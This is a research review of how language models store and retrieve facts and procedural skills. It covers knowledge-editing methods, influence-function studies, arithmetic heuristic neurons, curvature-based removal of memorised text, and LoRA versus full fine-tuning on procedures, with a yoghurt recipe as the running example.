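Other researchers have tried to put whole passages into a model, which is closer to editing a protocol. An obvious approach is to convert the passage into triples first. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting that Paul Wight founded NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appointed Martin Allen as its chief executive. The sentence becomes two edits, one for the company Wight founded and one for its chief executive. These edits leave out Bergen and the fact that Wight made the appointment.

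Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, measured how much this matters. They gave each editing method the same new fact in three forms: a single clean triple, a paragraph that contained the fact, and all the triples that ChatGPT could extract from the paragraph. These are the results for invented facts on GPT-J:

| Method | Single triple | Paragraph | Triples extracted from the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
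| ROME | 99.6% | not tested | 16.7% |
| MEMIT | 99.5% | not tested | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.7% | 2.7% | 21.0% |
| IKE | 89.6% | 74.2% | 47.1% |

With real changes from Wikipedia, MEMIT's accuracy fell from 99.8% for single triples to 2.3% for extracted ones.

IKE is the most informative method here because it puts the new information in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Its accuracy was much lower with the extracted triples than with the paragraph, so converting the paragraph into triples must have lost something useful. Accuracy fell much further with ROME and MEMIT, which suggests that these methods also had trouble storing the triples.

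Some of the loss comes from careless extraction. In one example, the researchers want the model to learn who heads the government of the United Kingdom, but the extracted triple is (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom). ROME and MEMIT attach a fact to its subject, so this edit would probably not help with a question that starts from the United Kingdom. A careful person could write better triples, so the experiment is stronger evidence against automatic conversion than against triples in general. A biography also depends much less on order than a recipe does.

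Newer methods work with whole passages of text. *AnyEdit* (2025) divides a long passage into chunks and takes the last token of each. It uses causal tracing to choose the layers, then changes the weights so that the vector at each of those tokens leads the model to produce the intended text. UnKE, an earlier method by Deng and colleagues, combines information from several layers and stores it in chosen MLP layers. Both methods can add far more than a triple to a model, but the papers introducing them measured success largely by whether the model could reproduce the passage.

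Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, instead tested models on individual facts from a passage. They trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion weights to predict each passage token by token, as in ordinary training. The models answered questions about the beginning of a passage well but did much worse on questions about the end, where one measure of overlap with the correct answer fell by up to 56%.

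The models had learned the later facts, but each as a continuation of what came before it. When the researchers put the preceding part of the passage back in front of the question, after making sure that it did not contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered.

Zhou and colleagues prove that training can cause this in a simplified transformer. Suppose the text contains one word that is relevant to the answer and another that is nearby by chance. Training links the answer to the combination of the two words. After one training step, the model gives the new answer when both words are present, but returns to an old one when the incidental word is missing.

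Splitting the passages into separate sentences made the models slightly better on later facts but worse on early ones, probably because words such as "he" and "it" no longer referred to anything. A recipe would have the same problem, because "Stir this back into the pot" means little without the step before it.

Their own remedy, COIN, adds a penalty to training:

*L*_align = average over tokens of KL(*P*(next token | all the preceding text) ‖ *P*(next token | last *k* tokens))

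KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the penalty pushes the model to make the same prediction from a short stretch of text as from the whole passage. COIN reduced the reliance on context by 45% and improved editing success by about a quarter. Relying less on context makes sense for a biography, where a date of birth should not depend on the previous sentence, but it might be the wrong aim for a protocol, where the correct next step can depend on something the cook did much earlier.

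A model can also learn to use text that isn't stored in its weights. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about passages that a search system retrieves for them. The models reached 92% accuracy on edits supplied as free text.

### Reciting a protocol and composing one

A model can produce a yoghurt recipe by reciting a page it saw many times in training, or by composing one from what it knows about milk, bacteria and recipes. The outputs might look alike but need different explanations. When reciting, the model can predict each line from the ones before it, so it needs no separate record of the order or the reasons. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in edited passages. To compose a recipe, the model has to choose the steps and put them in a workable order.

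Ryle drew a similar distinction between possessing knowledge as a museum does and as a workshop does. He imagined someone who can recite a table of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley, but cannot use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village along the way.

Researchers could test a model for the same weakness by asking for the fourth step of the recipe without the first three, doubling the amount of milk, or saying that the cook has already cooled the milk and asking what to do next. A model that can only recite the recipe should struggle with these requests. A model that passes may still have memorised the recipe, but it can do more than recite it. Researchers would not learn this by having the model reproduce a passage, as in the tests of AnyEdit and UnKE, or answer questions about single facts in it.

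What a developer should look for also depends on whether the model recites a protocol or composes it. A recited protocol is in a sense stored, but as a whole passage rather than a set of triples, and a developer who blocks the recitation may leave the model able to compose an equivalent. Asking about a late step on its own is a poor test of whether the passage is gone, because the opening lines might still prompt the model to recite it. If the model composes the protocol each time, its weights may not contain the protocol at all.

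## How a model learns and carries out a skill

A model that composes a yoghurt recipe afresh each time must have learned something other than the recipe. Calling this a skill describes what the model can do but not what its weights contain. The model might have memorised so many cases that few questions are new to it. It might have learned one general method, as a child learns long addition. Or it might have learned many partial rules that together usually give the right answer.

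Researchers have mostly studied how models learn and carry out skills using arithmetic and other simple mathematics, because they can vary the questions endlessly and mark the answers automatically. The main studies all use harmless tasks, so their findings apply to laboratory work or hacking only by analogy.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's answers would change if its developer left a document out of the training data, without retraining the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced approximations that made the technique practical for language models with up to 52 billion weights.

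Let *f* be the log-probability of the model's answer, *L*(*x*) the model's prediction error on document *x*, and θ the weights. Then:

influence of *x* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*; θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction of movement in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. Training on *x* moves the weights against ∇*L*(*x*) to reduce the error. If that movement also makes the answer more probable, the influence is positive. *H* describes curvature, or how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which a single document can shift the weights easily because the shift barely raises the error on the rest of the data.

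Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions, for which it wrote out its working. In the reasoning questions, both models calculated the same slopes of lines between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved simple equations. The researchers then ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on each answer, and searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

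| Questions | Answer in the top 500 documents, 7B model | Answer in the top 500 documents, 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's figure was probably lower because its factual questions were more obscure. A lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain the low figures for reasoning. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, although they found a complete answer for only one.

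The documents that most influenced reasoning answers often showed how to do the calculation. Pages that gave the formula for a slope, or computer code for it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A page that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which was usually not true of pages that helped with factual questions. This pattern held for three of the four combinations of model and reasoning task. Each document also tended to influence a reasoning answer less than a factual one, after adjusting for how much information the answer contained.

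Reasoning and factual questions differ in other ways, so a comparison like this needs careful controls. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, length alone distinguished mathematics problems from trivia questions about 96.5% of the time. Ruis and colleagues repeated their experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning ones but required no reasoning, and the shared influence mostly disappeared. They concede that the layout of the working accounts for some of this influence.

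Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combined procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers. If so, a developer cannot trace a skill to a short list of pages, which matters for filtering training data. But the sample of 5 million documents is only a small part of the models' training data, and it may have missed rare pages that mattered most for reasoning. The researchers think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics. Another limitation is that they calculated influence only through the MLP layers and ignored fine-tuning.

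### Checking the estimates by retraining

Influence functions may not be reliable enough for this job. They performed poorly in most of the settings that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* The approximations introduce errors, and a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. When they removed influential documents from a 7B model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. They did not have the compute to repeat this check for the original training, which is the stage their conclusions are about.

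In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures written in sentences, and short pieces of code with their results. It covered single operations and multiplication followed by addition. The 200 test problems used addition followed by multiplication, an order that never appeared in training.

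When a model with 152 million weights had just begun to solve these problems, Lee and colleagues continued its training several times with a different eighth of the data missing. These are the averages over three runs:

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Procedures in sentences | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

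The model needed worked examples of the procedure, but descriptions of it made little difference. If troubleshooting works the same way, a forum thread diagnosing a runny batch of yoghurt could teach a model more than a manual's advice on diagnosis. But the worked examples had the same layout as the test questions. A model that hadn't seen them might have been able to do the calculation without knowing how to set out the answer, so the score of zero without them probably exaggerates their importance.

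Lee and colleagues' results also show a weakness in influence scores. Their method follows every update to the weights. Over a full training run of a smaller model, its scores hardly predicted the effects of retraining, with a rank correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Over stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Even over these short stretches, the ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a new run with a different random starting point, although the patterns for whole types of data did. This is a reason to trust Ruis and colleagues' findings about kinds of document more than their ranking of particular pages, but it does not refute them, because they used a different method.

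Computer code was heavily over-represented among the documents that influenced reasoning, both those that helped and those that hurt, and later work gives this finding some support. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that code examples helped with mathematics and mathematics examples helped with code. When they used the influence scores to choose harder mathematics problems and easier coding ones, a 7B model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, a gain of about three problems out of 30. Its coding accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points.

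*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) goes further and starts a model's training on abstract data that a few lines of code can generate, before the model learns much about the world. This speeds up later training and improves the model's language, code and mathematics. Part of a model's skill may therefore not be tied to any subject, so removing every page about microbes from the training data could leave that part intact.

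### One subtraction, many rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, answer arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. To find which parts of a model the answer depended on, they replaced the activations of one part at a time with activations from a different problem. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

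The researchers then plotted how active each of these neurons became for different pairs of numbers. Many followed a simple rule. One neuron is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules.

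A simplified version of 226 − 68 shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. The first rule below belongs to the real neuron, and the other two are invented but of a type that the researchers found. Each needs only partial information. The last digits, 6 and 8, are enough to show that the answer ends in 8. Each rule adds one point to every number that fits it:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
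|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

None of these rules is a method for subtraction or contains the fact that 226 − 68 is 158. In the real model, many more rules contribute, with different strengths.

When the researchers switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The effect on other sums was smaller. The model could still answer many of the affected sums because other rules supported the same answer. When it got a sum wrong, it still had relevant rules, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. In saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, and the researchers saw no sign that they had replaced an earlier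 method.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which may understate how organised it is. They examined neurons one at a time, looking for patterns that people recognise. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons and found separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one test, the model was adding 347 + 231 = 578. The researchers replaced the activations of its units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773, and the model answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps like this changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

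Together, the groups included about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, and the main tests avoided sums that involve carrying. Still, the groups make the rules look more orderly. Baeumel and colleagues also cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which found one pathway for the rough size of an answer and another for its last digit. The first two rules in the table divide the task in much the same way.

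Models also seem to use the same rules for more than one kind of question. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as plain sums, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. They then took calculations that Llama 3 8B got right as code or a word problem but wrong as a plain sum, and copied these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

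That result is less decisive than it looks, because the activations come from late in the network and may already contain the answer. If so, the transplant supplied the answer without repairing the calculation. Still, arithmetic appears more unified than the recall of countries' official languages, for which OLMo-2-7B depended on different parts of the network in each question format.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to longer sums, which no single step of the network could handle. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Between 63% and 92% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from either lining up the numbers wrongly or making a carrying mistake in a column that added up to 9 or 10. People make the same mistakes in long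 addition, so these models may have followed something closer to a method. But the errors alone are not enough to establish how the models worked, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### What survives when memorised text goes

If arithmetic depends on many narrow rules, it might be more fragile than a skill that relies on parts the model uses all the time. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to stop a model from reciting its training text without giving it a list of passages to forget.

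Their method uses curvature, the quantity that *H* describes in an influence function. Suppose a researcher changes the weights slightly in one direction and measures the model's error on thousands of texts. The average error rises steeply if the model uses that direction for many kinds of text, but barely changes if it uses the direction for only one memorised passage, even though the error on that passage rises sharply. Memorised passages should therefore depend on directions in which the average error is nearly flat.

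To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues wrote a grid of weights as a sum of simple components:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where the curvature of component (*i*, *j*) is approximately λᵢμⱼ

Each component responds to a pattern *v*ⱼ in the layer's input and writes *u*ᵢ to its output. The number μⱼ is large if the pattern is strong in ordinary text, and λᵢ is large if changes to that output strongly affect the error. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until they made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, which they chose by testing the edit on known memorised passages.

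The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on each type of task:

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed mathematics even more than the recall of facts, although a division of knowledge into facts and skills would group mathematics with logic. The edit evidently does not affect all skills alike.

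The difference can appear within a single problem. In one question, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, and the task is to find the total. The edited model set out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Some of the logic tests may overstate how much ability the edited model kept. On true-or-false questions, a model that drops from 60% to 50%, the score expected from guessing, still keeps 83% of its score. But the edited model kept at least 95% of its score on every logic test, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that it permanently erased the memorised text.

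They can only speculate about why arithmetic suffered. The model might have memorised some sums, used narrow rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found, or had a precise mechanism that few texts require. In their results for facts, recall of common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but recall of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. So perhaps the damage depends on how much of the training text uses a piece of knowledge, whether it is a fact or part of a skill.

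On that view, an edit of this kind could remove some troubleshooting abilities and leave others. It could leave the ability to rule out causes one by one, which probably relies on widely used parts of the model, but remove the ability to recognise the smell of one unusual contaminant, which would depend on more specialised parts.

### Learning by practice

People need practice as well as reading to become skilled. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), the psychologist John Anderson proposed that a learner starts with facts they can state and consults them one at a time to work out what to do. Practice then compiles these facts into procedures by building them into rules for action, so the learner no longer has to recall them, and by merging steps that regularly follow one another into a single step.

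A beginner making yoghurt remembers that hot milk kills the starter, recalls the safe temperature, reads the thermometer, compares the two numbers and decides to wait. After enough batches, the same person glances at the thermometer and waits. Further practice strengthens the rules that work and adjusts when they apply. The learner may forget the original fact, as people sometimes forget a phone number they can still dial.

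A model gets no practice of this kind in its original training, because it predicts text about what people did. Reinforcement learning is closer to practice, because the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

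The model clearly improved through its own attempts, but it might have learned new procedures or just become more reliable at using old ones. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. With enough tries, models without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as models with it, which suggests that practice had mainly made good approaches more frequent. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a new skill. They taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine two of them. The model could then combine more than two. The two results are compatible if practice adds most when a task requires combining things the model can already do separately.

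This partly resembles Anderson's merging of steps, but practice lets people skip steps, whereas R1-Zero wrote longer working as its training went on. It may have become more like a careful beginner who has learned which facts to consult and when to check the result, in which case it would still need the facts. If a model had compiled the facts instead, deleting the one about hot milk would not affect its ability to make yoghurt. Researchers could test whether a model still needs the facts by training it on a harmless task with reinforcement learning, deleting a fact that the task depends on, and checking whether it can still do the task.

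Models that have had this sort of practice still benefit from written instructions. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) collected 32 million short procedures from other models' written reasoning and let three reasoning models consult them while solving problems in mathematics, science and coding. Accuracy was 19.5% higher than without the procedures. The gain was 8.9% in a fairer comparison, against models that had the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them. Ordinary documents helped reasoning models little and sometimes made them worse.

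A user can therefore supply part of a skill as text, much as they can paste in a missing fact. A model with a weakened ability to troubleshoot might recover some of it from good instructions, if it can still work out which instruction applies.

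## Whether know-how divides into stored content and retrieval machinery

A fact can remain in a model's weights after the model stops being able to retrieve it, which is a good reason to distinguish stored content from retrieval machinery. Know-how might fit this distinction in three ways, and a developer would need to remove something different in each case.

### Three possible answers

On the storage view, know-how is just longer stored content:

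1. A model can store any text it has seen often enough, including a long procedure.
2. Practitioners can write their know-how down, as text or as a set of facts.
3. The model fetches this material with the same machinery that it uses for triples.

A developer could then delete a dangerous procedure in much the same way as a fact, and leave the machinery alone.

On the machinery view, a skill is a mechanism with no separate content:

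1. A model with a skill can handle cases it has not met before.
2. No stored item contains the answer to such a case.
3. The model must therefore compute the answer, using a mechanism that works on whatever input it receives.

A developer would have to damage the mechanism, which would also impair every harmless task that uses it. One could object to premise 2 that a stored rule, such as "cool the milk before adding the starter", covers batches nobody has made yet, but Ryle's regress applies to such rules too.

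On the mixed view, know-how has several ingredients:

1. Most practical tasks need facts about the subject, procedures that work for many subjects, and access to both at the right moment.
2. A model can lose any one of these and keep the others.
3. Tasks differ in how much of each they need.

A developer would then have to work out which ingredient is specific to the dangerous task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) assumes a similar division in order to estimate the size of secret models. It treats a model's weights as the sum of three shares, for facts, procedural skills and language, and argues that better training can fit the same skills, but not the same facts, into fewer weights. The paper does not show that the three shares occupy different weights.

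The mixed view is also hard to refute, because almost any result would fit it unless its supporters say in advance which ingredient a task depends on.

### Reciting sequences and searching graphs

The storage view works best for a protocol that a model recites word for word, and the machinery view for a task such as finding a route through a network when the prompt lists every connection. In that task, the model doesn't have to remember anything about the network. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer with 25 million weights to do close equivalents of both tasks.

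For recitation, they used 196,000 sequences of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences have no pattern, so the model could only memorise them. A blind guess at one token costs log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and the model had to predict 63 tokens in each sequence, so:

memory of a sequence = max(0, 63 × 11 + Σ log₂ *P*(token | the tokens before it))

A model that is certain of every token scores 693 bits, and one that guesses scores zero.

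The procedure was breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of a starting point, then their neighbours, and so on until it reaches a target. Each prompt described a network of 32 points, and the model had to write out every step of the search. It did this perfectly for 93% of networks it had not seen before.

Peng and colleagues then taught the model something new while allowing only some of its weights to change. In one experiment it learned depth-first search, which follows a single route as far as it goes before backing up, and in another it learned new random sequences. They divided attention into query-key weights, which determine the positions a head reads from, and value-output weights, which determine what it copies from them. Because the MLP layers contain nearly four times as many weights as either half of attention, the researchers also tried training a random part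 of the MLP layers about the size of one half.

| Weights trained | New procedure: accuracy | Old memories kept | New memories: bits per trained weight | Old procedure: steps still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 91% | 54% | 1.54 | 23% |
| Value-output | 91% | 19% | 2.30 | almost 0% |
| All MLP | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49% |
| Part of MLP | 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 60% |

The first two columns of results come from teaching the model depth-first search, and the last two from teaching it new sequences. The last column uses a lenient measure, because it gives credit for single steps when the earlier ones are supplied. After learning new sequences, no version of the model could complete a whole search.

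The MLP layers were best at learning memories, and attention was best at learning procedures. On procedures, though, the full MLP layers came within a point of attention, and the gap grew to about five points only when the two had the same number of weights. MLP layers can evidently learn procedures, but less efficiently than attention.

Changing the value-output weights made the model forget more of the old sequences than changing the MLP layers did, even though value-output weights are worse at storing new ones. This suggests that the old memories depended on the value-output weights for something besides storage.

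### Losing a memory and losing access to it

Peng and colleagues thought that the value-output weights might help the model reach memories stored elsewhere. To test this, they replaced the weights in one part of the model with random ones, retrained the whole model and measured which abilities returned. If the part had only supported an ability, that ability should return quickly, because most of what it needs is still there.

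For breadth-first search, the model recovered fastest after resetting the MLP layers, more slowly after resetting the value-output weights, more slowly still after resetting the query-key weights, and slowest after resetting all of attention. Most of the procedure therefore seems to have been in attention.

To test where memories are stored, researchers took a model trained only on random sequences, reset one part, and retrained the model on a tenth of the sequences. They then tested it on the other nine-tenths. Random sequences can't be inferred from one another, so any memory that returned must have survived in the parts they had not reset.

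When the model had relatively few sequences to store, 42% of the untrained memories returned after resetting the query-key weights, 35% after resetting the value-output weights, and none after resetting the MLP layers. The query-key weights alone had room for all these sequences, yet the model seems to have stored them in the MLP layers. When there were more sequences than the MLP layers could hold, a trace (0.26%) survived resetting those layers, presumably in attention. However, resetting the MLP layers destroys far more weights than resetting either set of attention weights, which might explain some of the difference.

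A simpler experiment supports the same explanation. Peng and colleagues repeated the training on depth-first search but mixed in 1% of the old sequences. Training the value-output weights then preserved 76% of the old memories instead of 19%. Training the query-key weights preserved 80% instead of 54%, and training the MLP layers preserved 56% instead of 28%. A model cannot learn the other 99% of the sequences from that 1%, so most of the memories that had seemed lost must still have been in the weights, and the small sample kept them retrievable.

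In this model, the storage view fits recitation and the machinery view fits graph search, but both tasks use attention, which carries out the search procedure and also provides access to the memories. Damaging attention to remove the procedure would therefore make many memories unreachable.

The experiments leave open whether a procedure can itself be a separate item. Peng and colleagues measured only how learning a procedure affects memories and how learning memories affects a procedure. They did not test whether breadth-first search can be removed without also removing depth-first search. If that were possible, a procedure would pass the selectivity test for stored content, even though it works as a mechanism.

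A model that can search a graph does not necessarily follow the textbook method. *GraphGhost* (2025) traced the computation in a small transformer that found paths with 98% accuracy, and reports that it differed from the way people look up connections, check them and assemble the shortest route. A developer who looked inside a model for the textbook steps might not find them.

### The same test on a pretrained model

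Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. The procedures were predicting a short program's output, turning a conversation into a software command, and answering from a passage even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. They used trivia questions for the facts.

These are the results for program outputs, with a separate experiment on new facts in the last column:

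| Weights trained | Program outputs predicted | Old facts kept | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 29.4% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| Value-output | 29.2% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| MLP | 21.1% | 6.8% | 92.2% |

Attention also did better than the MLP layers on the other two procedures. Training the query-key weights again preserved the most old knowledge, but this time training the MLP layers lost more of it than training the value-output weights. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic procedures use some facts and so rehearse access to them, as the 1% sample did. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

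The parts were not matched in size, and this model's MLP layers have about 14 times as many weights as its query-key grids. But lack of room cannot explain why the query-key weights learned only 1% of the new facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a limit of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so the roughly 22 million query-key weights could hold nearly 3,000 bits for each of the 15,000 answers. A more likely reason is that these weights control only where a head reads from, which is a poor way to record an answer. Size might still partly explain why training them did so little damage, but the value-output weights are equally numerous, and training those preserved only half as many facts.

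### Procedures that low-rank training did not install

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) studied how widely a model's weights have to change when it learns a procedure.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper method that leaves each original grid of weights *W* alone and learns a small correction:

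*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The rank of a correction is the number of independent directions it uses, which here is at most *r*. For a grid of 2,048 by 2,048, a correction of rank 16 needs about 65,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

The procedures were flowcharts for customer service: booking travel (14 steps), helping users of the video-call program Zoom (14 steps) and handling insurance claims (55 steps). The models never saw the flowcharts. They learned from thousands of synthetic conversations that followed them, and then each held 200 conversations with simulated customers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how well they had followed the procedure, from 1 to 5. A second judge, GPT-4.1, rated the same conversations, and its scores are in brackets:

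| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 2.54 (3.64) | 2.10 (3.10) | 4.11 (4.32) |
| Zoom support | 3.99 (4.34) | 4.14 (4.43) | 4.50 (4.56) |
| Insurance claims | 1.90 (3.15) | 2.10 (3.33) | 4.47 (4.17) |

Dennis and colleagues also tried ranks 16 and 64 on travel booking, and no LoRA model scored above 2.54 with the first judge. The models finished more than 95% of their conversations, but skipped decisions, missed information or ended too early. Both judges rated full fine-tuning higher every time, although the differences were much smaller with GPT-4.1 and almost disappeared for Zoom support.

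Dennis and colleagues then measured the changes that full fine-tuning had made. The average effective rank of a grid's update (roughly the number of directions that matter) was between 761 and 1,026. The best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries). The MLP layers had the highest effective ranks, up to 1,872 in the insurance model. They conclude that procedural knowledge is spread across the weights in a way that LoRA cannot capture at practical ranks.

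Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is more favourable to LoRA. The company tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) for every run and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and reasoning. Dennis and colleagues used only one learning rate for LoRA, but it was ten times their rate for full fine-tuning, the ratio Thinking Machines recommends, so a bad learning rate is probably not the only reason the results differ.

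The difference in how the two groups measured success matters more. Thinking Machines judged its supervised training by how well the models predicted text. By that measure LoRA also did better in the travel experiment, with an error of 0.81 against 0.89, although it followed the procedure less well. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned or lost a procedure should therefore test it by having it carry out the procedure.

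Overfitting is another possible explanation. The LoRA model's error on unseen conversations began to rise after three passes through the data, but training continued for twenty. Dennis and colleagues say they selected the best saved copy of the fully fine-tuned model, but do not say they did so for LoRA. If they tested the final LoRA models, overfitting could have lowered those models' scores and could also explain why higher ranks did worse on travel booking.

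### What the shape of an update can show

Peng and colleagues found that attention is the best place to teach a procedure, while Dennis and colleagues found the highest-rank changes in MLP layers. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Peng and colleagues trained one part of the model at a time and measured what the model could then do. Dennis and colleagues let every part change and measured the rank of each change, and a high-rank change is not necessarily important.

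The procedures also differ. Breadth-first search is one short rule for any network, and the prompt supplies the network. An insurance flowchart is a set of 55 fairly arbitrary steps the model has to remember, and the model also learned menus, settings and error codes from the Zoom conversations. Learning a flowchart is partly memorisation, so one would expect the MLP layers to be involved. The same may be true of the ordinary training data that Thinking Machines used, where LoRA worked better on MLP layers than on attention layers.

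Teaching the same models an equal amount of factual material and comparing the updates would help to settle this, but Dennis and colleagues report no such experiment. They cite earlier successes of LoRA with facts, although *MoRA* (2024) found that LoRA also has trouble memorising arbitrary facts, specifically pairs of random identifiers. A high-rank update might simply mean that a model has learned a lot.

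Other studies are consistent with this explanation. When *Behemoth* (2026) changed a single fact in a small model trained on synthetic data, fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions accounted for 95% of the update. This update is much closer to low rank, but one fact is hardly comparable with thousands of conversations. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that the rank of an update grows as a model trains on more data, and that in training on code, updates to MLP layers have higher rank than updates to attention layers.

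*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) comes closest to the missing control. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on equal amounts of instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code. In the larger model, the updates had effective ranks of 81.6%, 81.0% and 81.7% of the maximum, compared with 92.8% for random noise. A measure that gives more weight to the strongest directions separated the three kinds of data in the smaller model, but instructions fell between Wikipedia and code. Articles with shuffled words produced the most concentrated updates, although there was little to learn from them.

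None of Altaf's datasets is purely factual or purely procedural, so facts and procedures may still differ. But a high rank is not evidence of such a difference without a comparison. An update's directions are more informative than its rank. Altaf found that updates from two runs on the same kind of data overlapped more than updates from runs on different kinds.

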